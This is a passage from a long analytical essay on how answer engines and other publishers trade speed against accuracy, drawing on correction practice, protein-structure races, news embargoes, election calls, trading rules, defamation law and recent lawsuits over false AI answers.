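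Watching pages for changes would catch the Kherson error but miss most of the errors described in the Stanford audit. In those, the chatbot usually found nothing relevant or used the wrong page, and the cited page may never change. A provider could find more of these errors by rerunning popular questions a day later, on a slower setting with more searching, and comparing the answers. Each question would need only one rerun, however many people had asked it. The provider would also have to separate errors from updates, because an early death toll may have been the best figure available when the engine gave it.

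Finding the affected answers is fairly easy if the log links each one to its source passage. Otherwise software has to search for the false claim by meaning, since one answer might mention the "western side" of the river and another the "right bank". A loose search would send corrections to people whose answers were right, while a strict one would miss people who needed them. The search should include later replies in the same conversation, which may have relied on the false claim.

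Facebook set a precedent for notifying users in April 2020, when it began contacting people who had liked, commented on or reacted to coronavirus posts that fact-checkers had debunked (Axios, *Facebook will notify users who engaged with coronavirus misinformation*, 2020). The policy didn't cover people who had only read a post. According to TIME, it was also limited to posts Facebook considered harmful, and campaigners at Avaaz wanted a broader policy. Avaaz had called for corrections to be sent to everyone who had seen a false post.

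A notice about an old question can embarrass someone who shares a phone, so it should appear inside the original conversation and not on the lock screen. A provider could also protect privacy by sending every app a list of corrected passages and letting the app search the user's history on the device. People who asked without an account might be impossible to reach. Users who get occasional corrections may also assume that every other answer is right. Social Media Today quotes research in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate.

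The last step is to publish a record of each error, with the false claim, the correct one, the dates, the cause and the approximate number of people who saw it. Newspaper corrections often leave out much of this. Of 600 published corrections described in The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* (2007), only 30% specified when the error had happened. The record should omit users' questions, and it may need to omit false claims about private individuals, because publishing them would spread them further. Its main weakness is that the provider could leave out embarrassing errors unless outsiders can compare the record with their own tests.

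Even a fairly good procedure loses people at each step. With invented but generous success rates, this is what would happen to 10,000 users who had received a wrong answer:

| Step | Success rate | Users remaining |
|---|---:|---:|
| The provider discovers the error | 50% | 5,000 |
| It finds the affected answer | 90% | 4,500 |
| It can contact the user | 60% | 2,700 |
| The user reads the notice | 30% | 810 |

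About 8% of the users who received a wrong answer would learn of the error. In the earlier example, an engine made 80 errors in 1,000 answers, and a three-second check prevented 40 of them. This correction procedure would reach about six or seven of the 80 users, some of them too late. To do as much good as the check, it would have to reach 40 of them in time.

### Whether cheap correction leads to less checking

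If errors are easy to fix, a provider may put less effort into preventing them. Whether it does depends on how correction changes the penalty for an error. In the earlier application of Shahanaghi's model, an exposed error carried a penalty of 2 and users noticed one error in ten, so the expected penalty per error was 0.2.

Notifying users exposes more errors. If notices reach 8% of users regardless of what they had already noticed, the share who know about an error rises from 10% to about 17%, and the expected penalty rises to 0.35. Users may be more forgiving of a provider that admits its mistakes, but the provider would have less reason to check than it did at the start only if forgiveness cut the penalty for an exposed error by more than 42%. If notices reached half of all users, the cut would have to be more than 80%.

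Freitag and colleagues found no sign of forgiveness on that scale. People trusted the CBC less after it retracted the story than after a third party questioned it, although the retraction was also much clearer evidence that the story was wrong. Notifying users of wrong answers therefore probably gives a provider more reason to check its answers before giving them.

Silent repair weakens a provider's incentive to check answers before giving them. Once the provider has removed a bad answer, journalists and auditors can't reproduce it, so fewer people learn that it existed. If that halved the share of errors exposed, the expected penalty would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Unless a law or a customer's contract requires notices, a provider would usually prefer silent repair, since it improves future answers without drawing attention to past ones.

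Newspapers offer some indirect evidence. Around 2009, John Russial surveyed 155 American newspapers and found that only half always had an editor check stories before posting them online. A quarter of the larger newspapers never did. Print newspapers had traditionally edited everything. Editors may have checked less because they could change an online story at any time, but newspapers were also cutting staff and trying to publish around the clock, and the survey can't separate these causes.

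A provider could test whether correcting answers later leads to less checking beforehand by introducing correction notices in some countries first. Outsiders could then compare how often the engine searched, and how many of its claims the cited pages supported, before and after the notices began. If checking fell only where users received notices, that would be good evidence that correction was replacing it.

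## Reducing the reward for being first

Scientists race to publish first, much as reporters do. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied laboratories that work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Their evidence that competition lowers quality is stronger than any from newsrooms, because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records dates and standard quality scores for each structure.

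### What rivals do to the quality of protein structures

To find a protein's structure, a team usually grows a crystal of it, fires X-rays at the crystal, and fits a model to the data. Hill and Stein combined three measures of how well teams did this. Resolution is the smallest distance the data can distinguish. R-free measures how well the model fits data that the team set aside while building it. The third measure is the share of the protein's building blocks that have unrealistic angles in the model. None of these depends on how interesting the protein is.

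The archive also shows when two teams were working on the same protein. Each team deposits its structure before publication, and the archive keeps it hidden for some months. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's became public. About 8% of the structures from university and industry laboratories were in a race.

But a team decides how fast to work based on the rivals it expects, whether or not they exist. Hill and Stein therefore estimated each project's potential, meaning the number of citations scientists could have expected from what they knew beforehand, such as the protein's organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

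The promising projects were over 60% more likely to end up in a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, cutting the time from collecting the data to depositing the structure by 11%. The structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure into roughly the bottom quarter.

The quality gap might exist because promising proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size shrank the gap by only about 10%, but size isn't a complete measure of difficulty. A better test uses structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to map a wide range of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about 20% of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to worry about rivals.

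The quality of the work fell as a protein's potential rose, by about 0.65 standard deviations in ordinary laboratories and 0.26 in structural-genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. On the least promising proteins, where few people were racing, the two kinds of laboratory did equally good work.

The structural-genomics groups were also much faster overall, averaging 0.6 years from data to deposit against 1.7 years elsewhere, largely because they seldom stopped to write a paper. A laboratory's total time is therefore a poor guide to how careful it was, just as response time is for an answer engine.

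Hill and Stein's direct comparison fits less well with their main finding, because structures that had been in races hardly differed in quality from those that hadn't. They explain that an actual race is a noisy sign of the competition a team expected. That is reasonable, but it means the main finding depends on indirect comparisons.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish a project, and randomly varied how much competition they were told to expect. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on it planned to take 11 months, compared with 17 for those told that a rival was unlikely. The group expecting a rival also scored 3.4% lower on an index of six checks, such as repeating key experiments. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed responded similarly. However, only about 8% of the people contacted completed the survey,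 and scientists may be reluctant to admit how much checking they would drop.

Other teams' later structures of the same proteins eventually close about three-quarters of the quality gap, but the first improvement takes an average of 3.1 years and usually requires a new experiment. Hill and Stein count between 18,963 and 54,816 repeated structures, depending on the definition, each costing $80,000 to $160,000, for a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The highest estimate includes every repeated structure, some of which scientists would probably have made anyway.

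In *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?*, Clancy assessed an earlier version of the study and judged the harm large enough to justify better incentives, but not so large that science is "irredeemably broken". That seems right, because racing teams cut weeks or months from projects that took more than a year and still produced structures that others could use.

### What a scientist loses by coming second

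A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), measured the reward that drives these races. It covered 1,611 races in which both teams had finished their work before either published. The losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, but still received 44% of the pair's total.

Scientists expected much worse. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine having submitted a paper, and compared their answers with the archive:

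| | Scientists' estimate | Measured |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first row by the last gives an expected loss of citations of about 16% using the scientists' figures and 0.6% using the measured ones, a 25-fold difference. The ratio is rough because the survey described a hypothetical case, but Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences are "catastrophic when they're probably not".

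People respond to what they think being first is worth, so if they overestimate it, publishing the real figure could reduce the pressure to rush without any new rule. AI companies might be overestimating it too. If a provider published how its users behaved when answers took three seconds longer, its rivals might learn that checking answers would hurt them less than they expected. The data could also show that it would hurt them more, and the companies with the best data have little reason to share it.

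Journal editors create most of the penalty for coming second, so they can reduce it. Scooped papers lose citations mainly because they end up in less prominent journals. Among papers in the same journal, the citation gap was only about 4%. *The importance of being second* (2018), an editorial in *PLOS Biology*, announced that scientists would have six months after a rival's paper appeared to submit their own study of the same thing. The editors argued that a result is more believable when two teams reach it independently. PLOS, the journal's nonprofit publisher, extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to its *Making strides in research reporting* (2021). The current version, in PLOS's *Complementary Research*, also protects a paper from anything a rival publishes after the paper is submitted.

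A journal can adopt this policy alone and have its own editors enforce it. The policy works even if other journals don't join, although a scooped team still loses its chance to publish in those journals. The public loses little, because the first paper still comes out as soon as it is ready.

The evidence that scoop protection improves research is mainly theoretical. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated competing scientists. Rewarding the first to publish led them to use smaller samples, and scoop protection, in the form of a larger reward for second-place results, weakened this effect. But Tiokhin told Biocompare, in *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*, that the reform is "no panacea". Reducing the reward for speed allows scientists to be more careful, but they still need an incentive to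 do so.

Structural biologists had a stronger custom in the field's early days. A team that announced it had grown crystals of a protein could expect others to leave that protein alone. Hill and Stein explain that the custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarce. Nothing but the community's disapproval enforced it, and that was enough only while the community was small.

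### Embargoes on research news

Journals go further and use news embargoes to stop reporters from racing to publish first. Reporters get a paper early if they agree not to publish before a set time (EurekAlert!, 2018). PLOS sends material out up to seven days ahead. Vincent Kiernan, who wrote a book on the system, told WNYC Studios' *Embargoed Science* that no reporter gets the story first or last.

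Journals and press services enforce embargoes by controlling access to forthcoming papers. In 2016, EurekAlert! cut off the website Motherboard and its parent company, Vice, for six weeks after Motherboard reported on a *Science* paper before its embargo lifted (NASW, *Embargo break and its consequences*, 2016). Such penalties can be arbitrary. Press Gazette's *Sun denies breaking embargo on Mars gas discovery story* describes a ban on the *Sun* that spared its sister newspapers, and quotes a complaint that people accused of a breach cannot appeal.

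Scientists face restrictions too, and Physics Today's *Who broke the embargo?* points out that these begin when they submit a paper, which may be months before it appears. An embargo also fails if someone not bound by it gets the news. When the website NASA Watch reported signs of water on Mars over a week early, NASA moved its press conference forward and *Science* rushed the paper online, according to Physics World's *Mind the hack*.

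We don't know whether embargoes make science news more accurate. Most science reporters think they do, but Kiernan disagreed in an essay for the American Physical Society. He argued that reporters with the same habits will probably make the same mistakes whether they have a day or a week, and that many spend the extra time on other stories. Reporters also cover Supreme Court rulings and tax bills without an embargo. These are arguments rather than measurements, but they fit the whisky story, in which websites had days to make a phone call and copied one another instead.

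Embargoes make the public wait longer for findings that reviewers have already approved. Parthasarathy (2006), in *Science in the News*, put the gap between acceptance and publication at several weeks or even months. Editing and production take up some of that time, so ending embargoes wouldn't eliminate the wait.

### How checking time became a trading advantage

Governments use a similar method for statistics that move financial markets. In 1985, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Statistical Policy Directive 3*, which requires agencies to announce release dates in advance and to publish monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the period they describe. The rules now cover 36 American indicators, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. The directive also barred government officials from commenting for an hour after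 each release. OMB (2023) proposed shortening this to 30 minutes, and OMB (2024) revised that one provision.

From the mid-1980s, the US Labor Department also gave reporters time to check their stories. It let them into a secure facility, usually 30 minutes before the 8:30 am release, and blocked outside communication until 8:30. Reporters could read the tables and write accurate stories without worrying that a rival would publish first, and the public still got the data at the scheduled time.

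News companies found it more profitable to use the half hour for loading the figures into high-speed data feeds, which they sold to traders. The feeds let traders act before other people had downloaded the release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the jobs and inflation figures, warned that traders gained from "even a few microseconds head start".

The department ended the lock-ups in June 2020. The bureau's *Announcing Discontinuation of the DOL Lock-Up Facility* (2020) argues that after the pandemic closed the facility that March, reporters still produced accurate stories within minutes of a release. Their stories appeared only slightly later than before, and at least one appeared earlier. This is weak evidence, because the bureau was defending a decision and gives no count of errors. But it suggests that reporters who know a subject well can cover a scheduled release without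 early access.

A single official source makes these rules easy to enforce, since nobody can publish figures they don't have. The remaining danger is that the source itself releases data at the wrong time. Revell (2026) reported in *BLS took steps to fix data release failures but watchdog says more* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics did this with inflation and employment data in 2024, and that the Labor Department's inspector general still wanted more safeguards two years later.

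### Election calls after 2000

American television networks share the cost of counting votes but compete to announce the winner. In 2000 the five main networks and the Associated Press (AP) used a jointly owned company, Voter News Service, for exit polls and counts. On election night the networks projected that Al Gore would win Florida just before 8 pm Eastern time, while some of the state's polling stations were still open, and withdrew the projection about two hours later. Soon after 2:15 am Fox projected that George W. Bush would win Florida and therefore the presidency. The other four networks followed within minutes. All five had retracted the call by about 4 am. Bush's official margin in Florida was 537 votes.

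Sharing the data did not end the race, because each network still wanted to interpret it first. It also led the networks to the same mistake, since the call for Bush relied partly on a Volusia County count that was wrong by about 20,000 votes in his favour. AP, which also kept its own count, never made that call.

Networks then promised not to call a state before all its polls had closed, and several said they would keep their decision desks, the teams that make the calls, from seeing competitors' calls. Hiding competitors' calls directly counters the copycat effect in Shahanaghi's model, because an analyst who doesn't know that Fox has called Florida can't treat that call as evidence or feel embarrassed about being late.

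The 2020 election suggests that the decision desks had become more independent. Fox called Arizona for Joe Biden on election night and AP followed about three and a half hours later, but the other main networks waited more than a week. Biden won the state by about 10,500 votes. Slow postal counts and fear of repeating the mistaken calls of 2000 probably also contributed to the wait.

Each network enforces its own rules. A network that breaks them risks a retraction in front of millions of people, a penalty that answer engines rarely face. Waiting also has drawbacks for the public. In 2020 the networks took four days to name a winner, but Donald Trump falsely claimed victory within hours of the polls closing.

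### Slowing down financial trading

Stock exchanges normally process orders one at a time. When news arrives, a trader who reacts a few microseconds before others can buy at the old price before the seller changes it. Firms therefore spend heavily on faster cables and radio links. The economists Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied 2015 trading in large British shares and found that such races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that eliminating them would make trading about 17% cheaper for other investors.

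Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim had proposed a remedy called a frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treats them as if they had arrived together, and trades them at a single price. Traders gain nothing by arriving early in the interval, so they have to compete on price.

A speed bump is a smaller change. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. During the delay, IEX can update the prices of certain orders already on its books, which protects them from faster traders. But when two traders both face the delay, the faster one still arrives first.

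The exchange's software enforces either rule, so traders can't break it there, but they can move to another exchange. The public waits a fraction of a second longer. Even so, slower trading can be hard to sustain. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading like other major exchanges.

If every answer engine added five seconds to its replies, the fastest engine would still answer first. To remove that advantage, the answers would have to reach the user at the same time, and the user would then need some other way to compare them.

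### A holding answer in the first hours

When an event has just happened, an engine could give what newsrooms call a holding statement, with what has been reported, by whom and when, what nobody has confirmed, and a link to live coverage. At 9 am on 3 January 2026, ChatGPT would have reported that news organisations were describing a raid on Caracas. It would have had to search first, so an engine using this approach has to search whenever a question may concern a recent event.

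The case for withholding early answers depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose 20% of direct answers in the first two hours would be false. Withholding them spares one person in five a false answer and delays a true one for the rest, so it is worthwhile if a false answer does more than four times as much harm as a delayed true one. If only 5% would be false, a false answer has to do more than 19 times as much harm. A holding answer that passes on attributed reports delays less information, which lowers both thresholds.

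The engine should drop the holding answer when it finds confirmation from a source in a position to know, such as a hospital or an election authority. Time since the event is a poor trigger by itself, because an official announcement may settle a question in minutes, while a death toll can stay uncertain for weeks. For evacuation routes and similar emergency information, the engine should send people straight to the official page.

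Google can withhold AI Overviews from searches about breaking news because its users still get links. A chatbot could do the same by showing links instead of a written answer. Any provider can do this alone, but it may lose users to a rival whose answers sound more certain.

### A common feed of confirmed facts

Providers could also pay for a shared feed of facts that trained editors had confirmed. Each entry would give the claim, the evidence, the time of the last check and anything still in dispute. Every engine would receive each entry at the same time, so none could gain an advantage by confirming the same facts sooner.

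A feed would spread the cost of human checking over many answers. If editors spent an hour on each of 100 facts a day at $50 an hour, the feed would cost $5,000 a day. Spread over 10 million questions, that is 0.05 cents per question, less than a tenth of the 0.56 cents for an automatic check of one claim in the earlier example. Editors can also call a hospital, which an engine usually doesn't do.

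The Labor Department's experience suggests that if some companies got entries even a minute early, they could advertise better coverage or sell the head start to traders. Relying on one feed also carries the risk seen in Florida, where there was too much reliance on one count. A mistake in the feed would reach every engine at once, and they would all agree on the wrong answer. Providers should therefore keep searching independently and flag any conflict with the feed, as AP could in 2000 because it had its own count.

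A feed would work best for election results, court rulings and official statistics, because an identifiable authority publishes them. It would help much less with wars and disputed killings, where the editors would have to choose which authority to believe. It would also miss most of the obscure details in the Stanford audit, such as the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian.

### An agreed minimum check

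For a few topics, providers could agree never to skip certain checks. For example, before answering a question about a drug dose or a polling place, an engine would open the page it cites, confirm that the page supports the claim, and look for a date. If every provider did this, none would lose users to a rival that answered faster by skipping the checks.

Providers could easily break such an agreement, because an answer looks the same when the engine has skipped a check, whereas a reporter who breaks an embargo does so in public. A provider might even skip checks unintentionally, since a latency budget can drop them when the system is busy. An agreement that nobody can monitor would probably break down as the structural biologists' custom did, although a handful of large AI companies could watch one another more easily than thousands of scientists could.

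Companies that agree to limit competition may break the law. A pact not to reply in under ten seconds would deny customers faster answers, which they value, and it might be illegal even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement. An agreement on a minimum level of verification would be legally risky if companies also treated it as a maximum.

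A common feed raises a different legal problem. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down Associated Press rules that let members keep their competitors out of the service. A feed owned by the largest AI companies would need to admit smaller companies on fair terms.

Regulators could avoid much of this risk by setting the minimum themselves, and providers could reduce the risk by leaving the job to an independent standards body open to everyone. The standard should specify the checks rather than how long users must wait, so that companies can compete to do the checks faster.

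### When every question starts its own race

Embargoes and statistical releases work because one organisation has the information first and chooses when everyone else gets it. Nobody controlled the timing this way for reporters covering the Caracas raid. Answer engines also compete on how fast they respond to each question, so an engine that covers an event an hour late can still lose users by taking 20 seconds to answer.

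This objection rules out an embargo for most questions. A holding answer and a common feed can reduce the pressure to cover events early, but they don't address a user's impatience while waiting for a reply. A minimum check helps with that only if every engine the user might switch to performs it.

A phone or browser company could give competing engines the same deadline. Its assistant could send a question to three engines, wait eight seconds, and show all the answers at once, much as a batch auction collects orders and executes them together. An engine that finished in two seconds would gain no advantage over one that spent the other six checking its answer. The company would enforce the deadline through its own software, so the engines wouldn't need to agree on one.

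The user would also see when the answers disagreed, which people normally can't do because they use only one engine. But three answers cost about three times as much as one, and engines that relied on the same mistaken report would still agree. The phone company might also favour its own engine. The design therefore best suits the small share of questions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and it depends on users accepting the eight-second wait, since they could open a faster app instead.

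## Raising the cost of being wrong

Even if a provider loses nothing by answering slowly, it can save money by skipping checks unless errors carry a penalty. Users notice few errors, so the penalty they impose (β in Shahanaghi's model) is small, but courts and regulators can add to it. The rule they apply matters as much as the size of the penalty, because some rules make checking the cheapest option for a provider, while others make it cheaper to refuse to answer or to stay unaware of its own errors.

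### The same errors under three rules

In the earlier break-even example, a check that cut the error rate from 8% to 4% cost the provider about $5,450 a day on a million questions. It avoided about 40,000 errors, at about 14 cents each. Suppose one error in a million leads to a legal claim, and each claim costs the provider $50,000 in damages and lawyers' fees. The expected legal cost is 5 cents per error, which is less than the cost of the check, so the provider saves money by skipping it.

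Society could still be better off with the check. If the average error does $1 of harm, avoiding 40,000 errors a day is worth $40,000, while the check costs the provider $5,450 and its users about $12,000 in waiting time.

Suppose 10,000 of the questions each day are about whether a named person has committed a crime. People sue over errors in these answers more often. If one in 10,000 such errors leads to a $50,000 claim, the expected legal cost is $5 per error. Checking these questions costs $55 a day, while declining to answer them would cost $400 a day if each refusal costs the provider 4 cents in future visits.

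| When the provider has to pay | Answer unchecked | Check, then answer | Decline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| For every error | $4,000 | $2,055 | $400 |
| Only if it skipped a reasonable check | $4,000 | $55 | $400 |
| Only if it knew the claim was false | $0 | $55 | $400 |

Under the first rule, the provider declines to answer, and users lose 9,200 correct answers a day. Under the second, it checks its answers, and would do so even if courts charged it only for the errors the check would have caught, which would cost it $2,000. Under the third, it does nothing until somebody complains.

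These figures are hypothetical, but the order of the choices by cost is fairly stable. Declining is the cheapest choice under the first rule unless a refusal costs the provider more than about 20 cents, and checking is the cheapest under the second unless a refusal costs less than about half a cent. The second rule needs a court that can find out whether the engine ran the check.

### What defamation law allows for urgency

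American law comes close to the third rule for public figures. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court extended this requirement to other public figures in 1967, in a joint decision on two cases that differed mainly in how urgent the news was.

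In one case, the *Saturday Evening Post* had accused Wally Butts, a college athletic director, of fixing a football game. The magazine had time to check the story but skipped obvious steps, and Butts kept his $460,000 award. In the other, an Associated Press reporter at a University of Mississippi riot had sent a dispatch accusing Edwin Walker, a retired general, of leading a charge against federal marshals. Walker lost his $500,000 award. Justice Harlan stressed in his opinion that only the riot story needed immediate publication.

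A year later the court held that failing to investigate is not reckless unless the publisher had serious doubts about the story. This gives publishers a reason not to check, since checking may create the doubts that a plaintiff needs to prove. The court weakened this incentive in 1989 by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of malice. Most states require private individuals, such as the two spectators on the *New York Post*'s front page, to prove only negligence.

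English law puts more of the burden on the publisher. Under section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013, a publisher has a defence if the statement was on a matter of public interest and it reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest. The Act replaced a defence from a 1999 case in which Lord Nicholls listed ten factors for judges to weigh, including the urgency of the matter and the steps the publisher had taken to verify the information. Judges still consider such factors, but not as a checklist.

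A publisher can also lose the defence after publication. In *Flood v Times Newspapers*, the courts protected a 2006 article about a police officer under investigation, but not the unchanged copy that stayed on the newspaper's website after the newspaper learned that the investigation had found no evidence against him.

In both countries, urgency excuses a publisher because the public needs the news, which is different from a customer expecting a quick reply. A search for a television producer's net worth, like the Butts story, is not urgent. The engine answers it within seconds because it was designed to, and a court would have little reason to accept that as an excuse. When someone asks about a raid that began an hour ago, the provider has a much better argument if the engine attributes what it reports.

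### Accuracy codes for broadcasters and newspapers

British broadcasters must follow accuracy rules whether or not anyone sues. Ofcom, the regulator, requires news to be reported with "due accuracy" under rule 5.1 of its Broadcasting Code, and rule 5.2 says that broadcasters should normally acknowledge and correct significant mistakes on air quickly. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and type of programme, so Ofcom can consider how fast a story was moving, but breaking news isn't exempt. Ofcom can fine most commercial television licensees up to £250,000 or 5% of their qualifying revenue, whichever is greater, and can revoke a licence.

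Television licensees must also keep recordings for 60 days, so Ofcom can see what viewers saw. Ofcom would need similar records to apply such a code to answer engines, because the user and the provider may be the only ones with a copy of an answer.

Most large British newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which the industry funds. Its code requires them to take care not to publish inaccurate information and to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. IPSO can order a newspaper to print a correction and decide where it goes. It can also fine newspapers up to £1 million for serious and systemic failures, but it imposed no fines in its first ten years. IPSO therefore makes errors more embarrassing than expensive. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* never joined, and a member that dislikes IPSO's decisions can leave when its contract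 ends.

### Whether penalties make publishers more accurate

There is better evidence that defamation law suppresses some reporting than that it reduces errors. In 2015 the political scientist Piero Stanig compared Mexican newspapers and found that they covered corruption less in states with harsher defamation laws. In 2004 Chris Dent and Andrew Kenyon compared Australian newspapers with American ones, which have stronger legal protection, and found that the American ones made more defamatory allegations against politicians and companies. Neither result shows how many of the missing stories were false. The laws could have stopped only false allegations, although Mexican officials who threatened journalists with prosecution were unlikely to have targeted only those.

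Liability can also make true reports more valuable. Daniel Hemel and Ariel Porat argued in 2019 that readers have more reason to believe a publisher that would have to pay for a lie. Shahanaghi's publisher gains credibility in the same way when it binds itself to wait. The gain from liability depends on readers knowing that the publisher is liable, and few people who read an AI Overview could say whether Google is.

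Medicine offers a cleaner test of deterrence. American service members treated in military hospitals cannot sue for negligence, while their families can. In 2019, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference to estimate that immunity from suits reduces inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of a lawsuit leads doctors to do more, but the extra tests seem to protect the doctor more than the patient. An answer engine could respond to liability in the same way, by adding checks that look good in court but catch few errors. Someone would need to measure how many errors a check catches before a court or regulator treated it as reasonable care.

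### Thirty minutes or a discount

Domino's Pizza used to promise American customers delivery within 30 minutes. If a pizza came late, it was at first free and later $3 off. In December 1993 a St. Louis jury awarded about $79 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages, to Jean Kinder, who was injured in 1989 when a Domino's driver ran a red light. Domino's dropped the guarantee within days and reportedly settled with her for $15 million. The company denied that the guarantee had made its drivers dangerous and said it was responding to the public perception that it had.

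Litigation ended Domino's 30-minute guarantee, but it is harder to say whether it made the roads safer, because customers still wanted hot pizza and drivers still earned more by delivering more pizzas. In 2007 the company went back to advertising 30-minute delivery, but as a slogan without a guarantee.

Kinder's case had several features that most cases of harm from a wrong answer lack. Her injuries were severe, she knew whose driver had hit her, and the guarantee gave the jury a simple explanation for his hurry. She was also a bystander who gained nothing from the fast delivery. Her nearest equivalent is someone an engine describes falsely to another person. Google's advertising of its speed might help such a person's lawyer, but only alongside evidence that Google had dropped a check to get it.

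### When the regulator has a deadline

Regulators also hurry to meet deadlines. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to finish most reviews by a target date, originally 12 months after a standard application and 6 months after a priority one. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that approvals clustered in the last two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new severe warning, compared with drugs approved at other times.

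Withdrawals are rare, so the first of those estimates has a margin of error from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data. In 2012, Carpenter and different colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence from advisory committees suggested that deadlines shortened the last stage of deliberation.

Pressure to cut verification can also come from inside an organization. In 2021 Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that drug regulators in several countries approved more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that these drugs had more adverse effects. They attribute this to officials finishing pending reviews to meet internal targets. A latency budget can similarly shorten an answer engine's final check, even when the engine has no competitor.

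Faster review also has large benefits. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients' earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most about 56,000 lost to drugs later withdrawn. The deadlines may have been worthwhile overall and still have made the approvals just before each deadline worse. A government that wanted to approve new answer engines before launch would face the same trade-off, and would do well to let its reviewers miss a target without penalty.

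### The first lawsuits over false AI answers

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote in *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) that early results in defamation cases favoured AI developers. The main one was *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its answer falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of wrongdoing. In May 2025 a Georgia court gave judgment to OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen several warnings, knew that ChatGPT made things up and didn't believe the answer, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court also counted OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce false output as evidence against recklessness.

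Two rulings in 2026 went the other way, though both came at an early stage, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him. In July, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss his case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and he is suing over 22 statements dating from 14 August onwards. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, had suggested that continuing to publish after such a notice might be enough to show actual malice.

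Starbuck still needs clear and convincing evidence about the state of mind of the people at Google responsible for the statements, which is difficult to get when no editor approves an engine's answers. He also has to show that other people read the statements. His complaint relies partly on a Google chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that the number was unreliable, but Adams accepted it as possible for now.

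James Keene, who pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and later helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, sued Google over its AI Overviews. He alleges that when people searched for his net worth, Google told them he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and linked to a Wikipedia page that didn't say this. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the September ruling that let most of his claim proceed. The judge distinguished *Walters* because a person using ordinary Google search wants facts and has no particular reason to doubt the summary. The link didn't protect Google either. A citation suggests to readers that they needn't look further, so an engine that attaches links it hasn't checked may be increasing its liability.

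Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the new complaint of 14 October adds false statements from as recently as late September, more than a year after Keene first complained. If he is right, Google's apologies didn't lead to a lasting fix.

| Case | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* (Delaware) | Settled in August 2025, with no ruling |
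| *Battle v. Microsoft* (Maryland) | In arbitration since 2024 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware) | Dismissal refused, July 2026; going ahead |
| *Keene v. Google* (Illinois) | Most of the claim survived, September 2026; no reply from Google to the new complaint by mid-October |
| Grybniak's suits against Google and X | Filed by June 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | Injunction, May 2026; Google said it would appeal |

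There are few cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted Sergii Grybniak's two lawsuits as the eighth and ninth in American courts. He says Google's and X's engines reported that a court had found he committed fraud, when it had found only that he failed to register a securities offering. None of the cases in the table concerns breaking news, and none of the plaintiffs needs to prove that haste caused the error. Liability can therefore apply whether a company skipped checks to answer faster or for another reason, such as the cost of computation.

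### Whether platform immunity covers generated text

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over information that somebody else provided, but not over information they are even partly responsible for creating. A search engine that shows an extract from a defamatory page is normally protected, but *Beyond the Search Bar* (Business Law Today, 2024) pointed out that an engine that writes a new sentence may not be.

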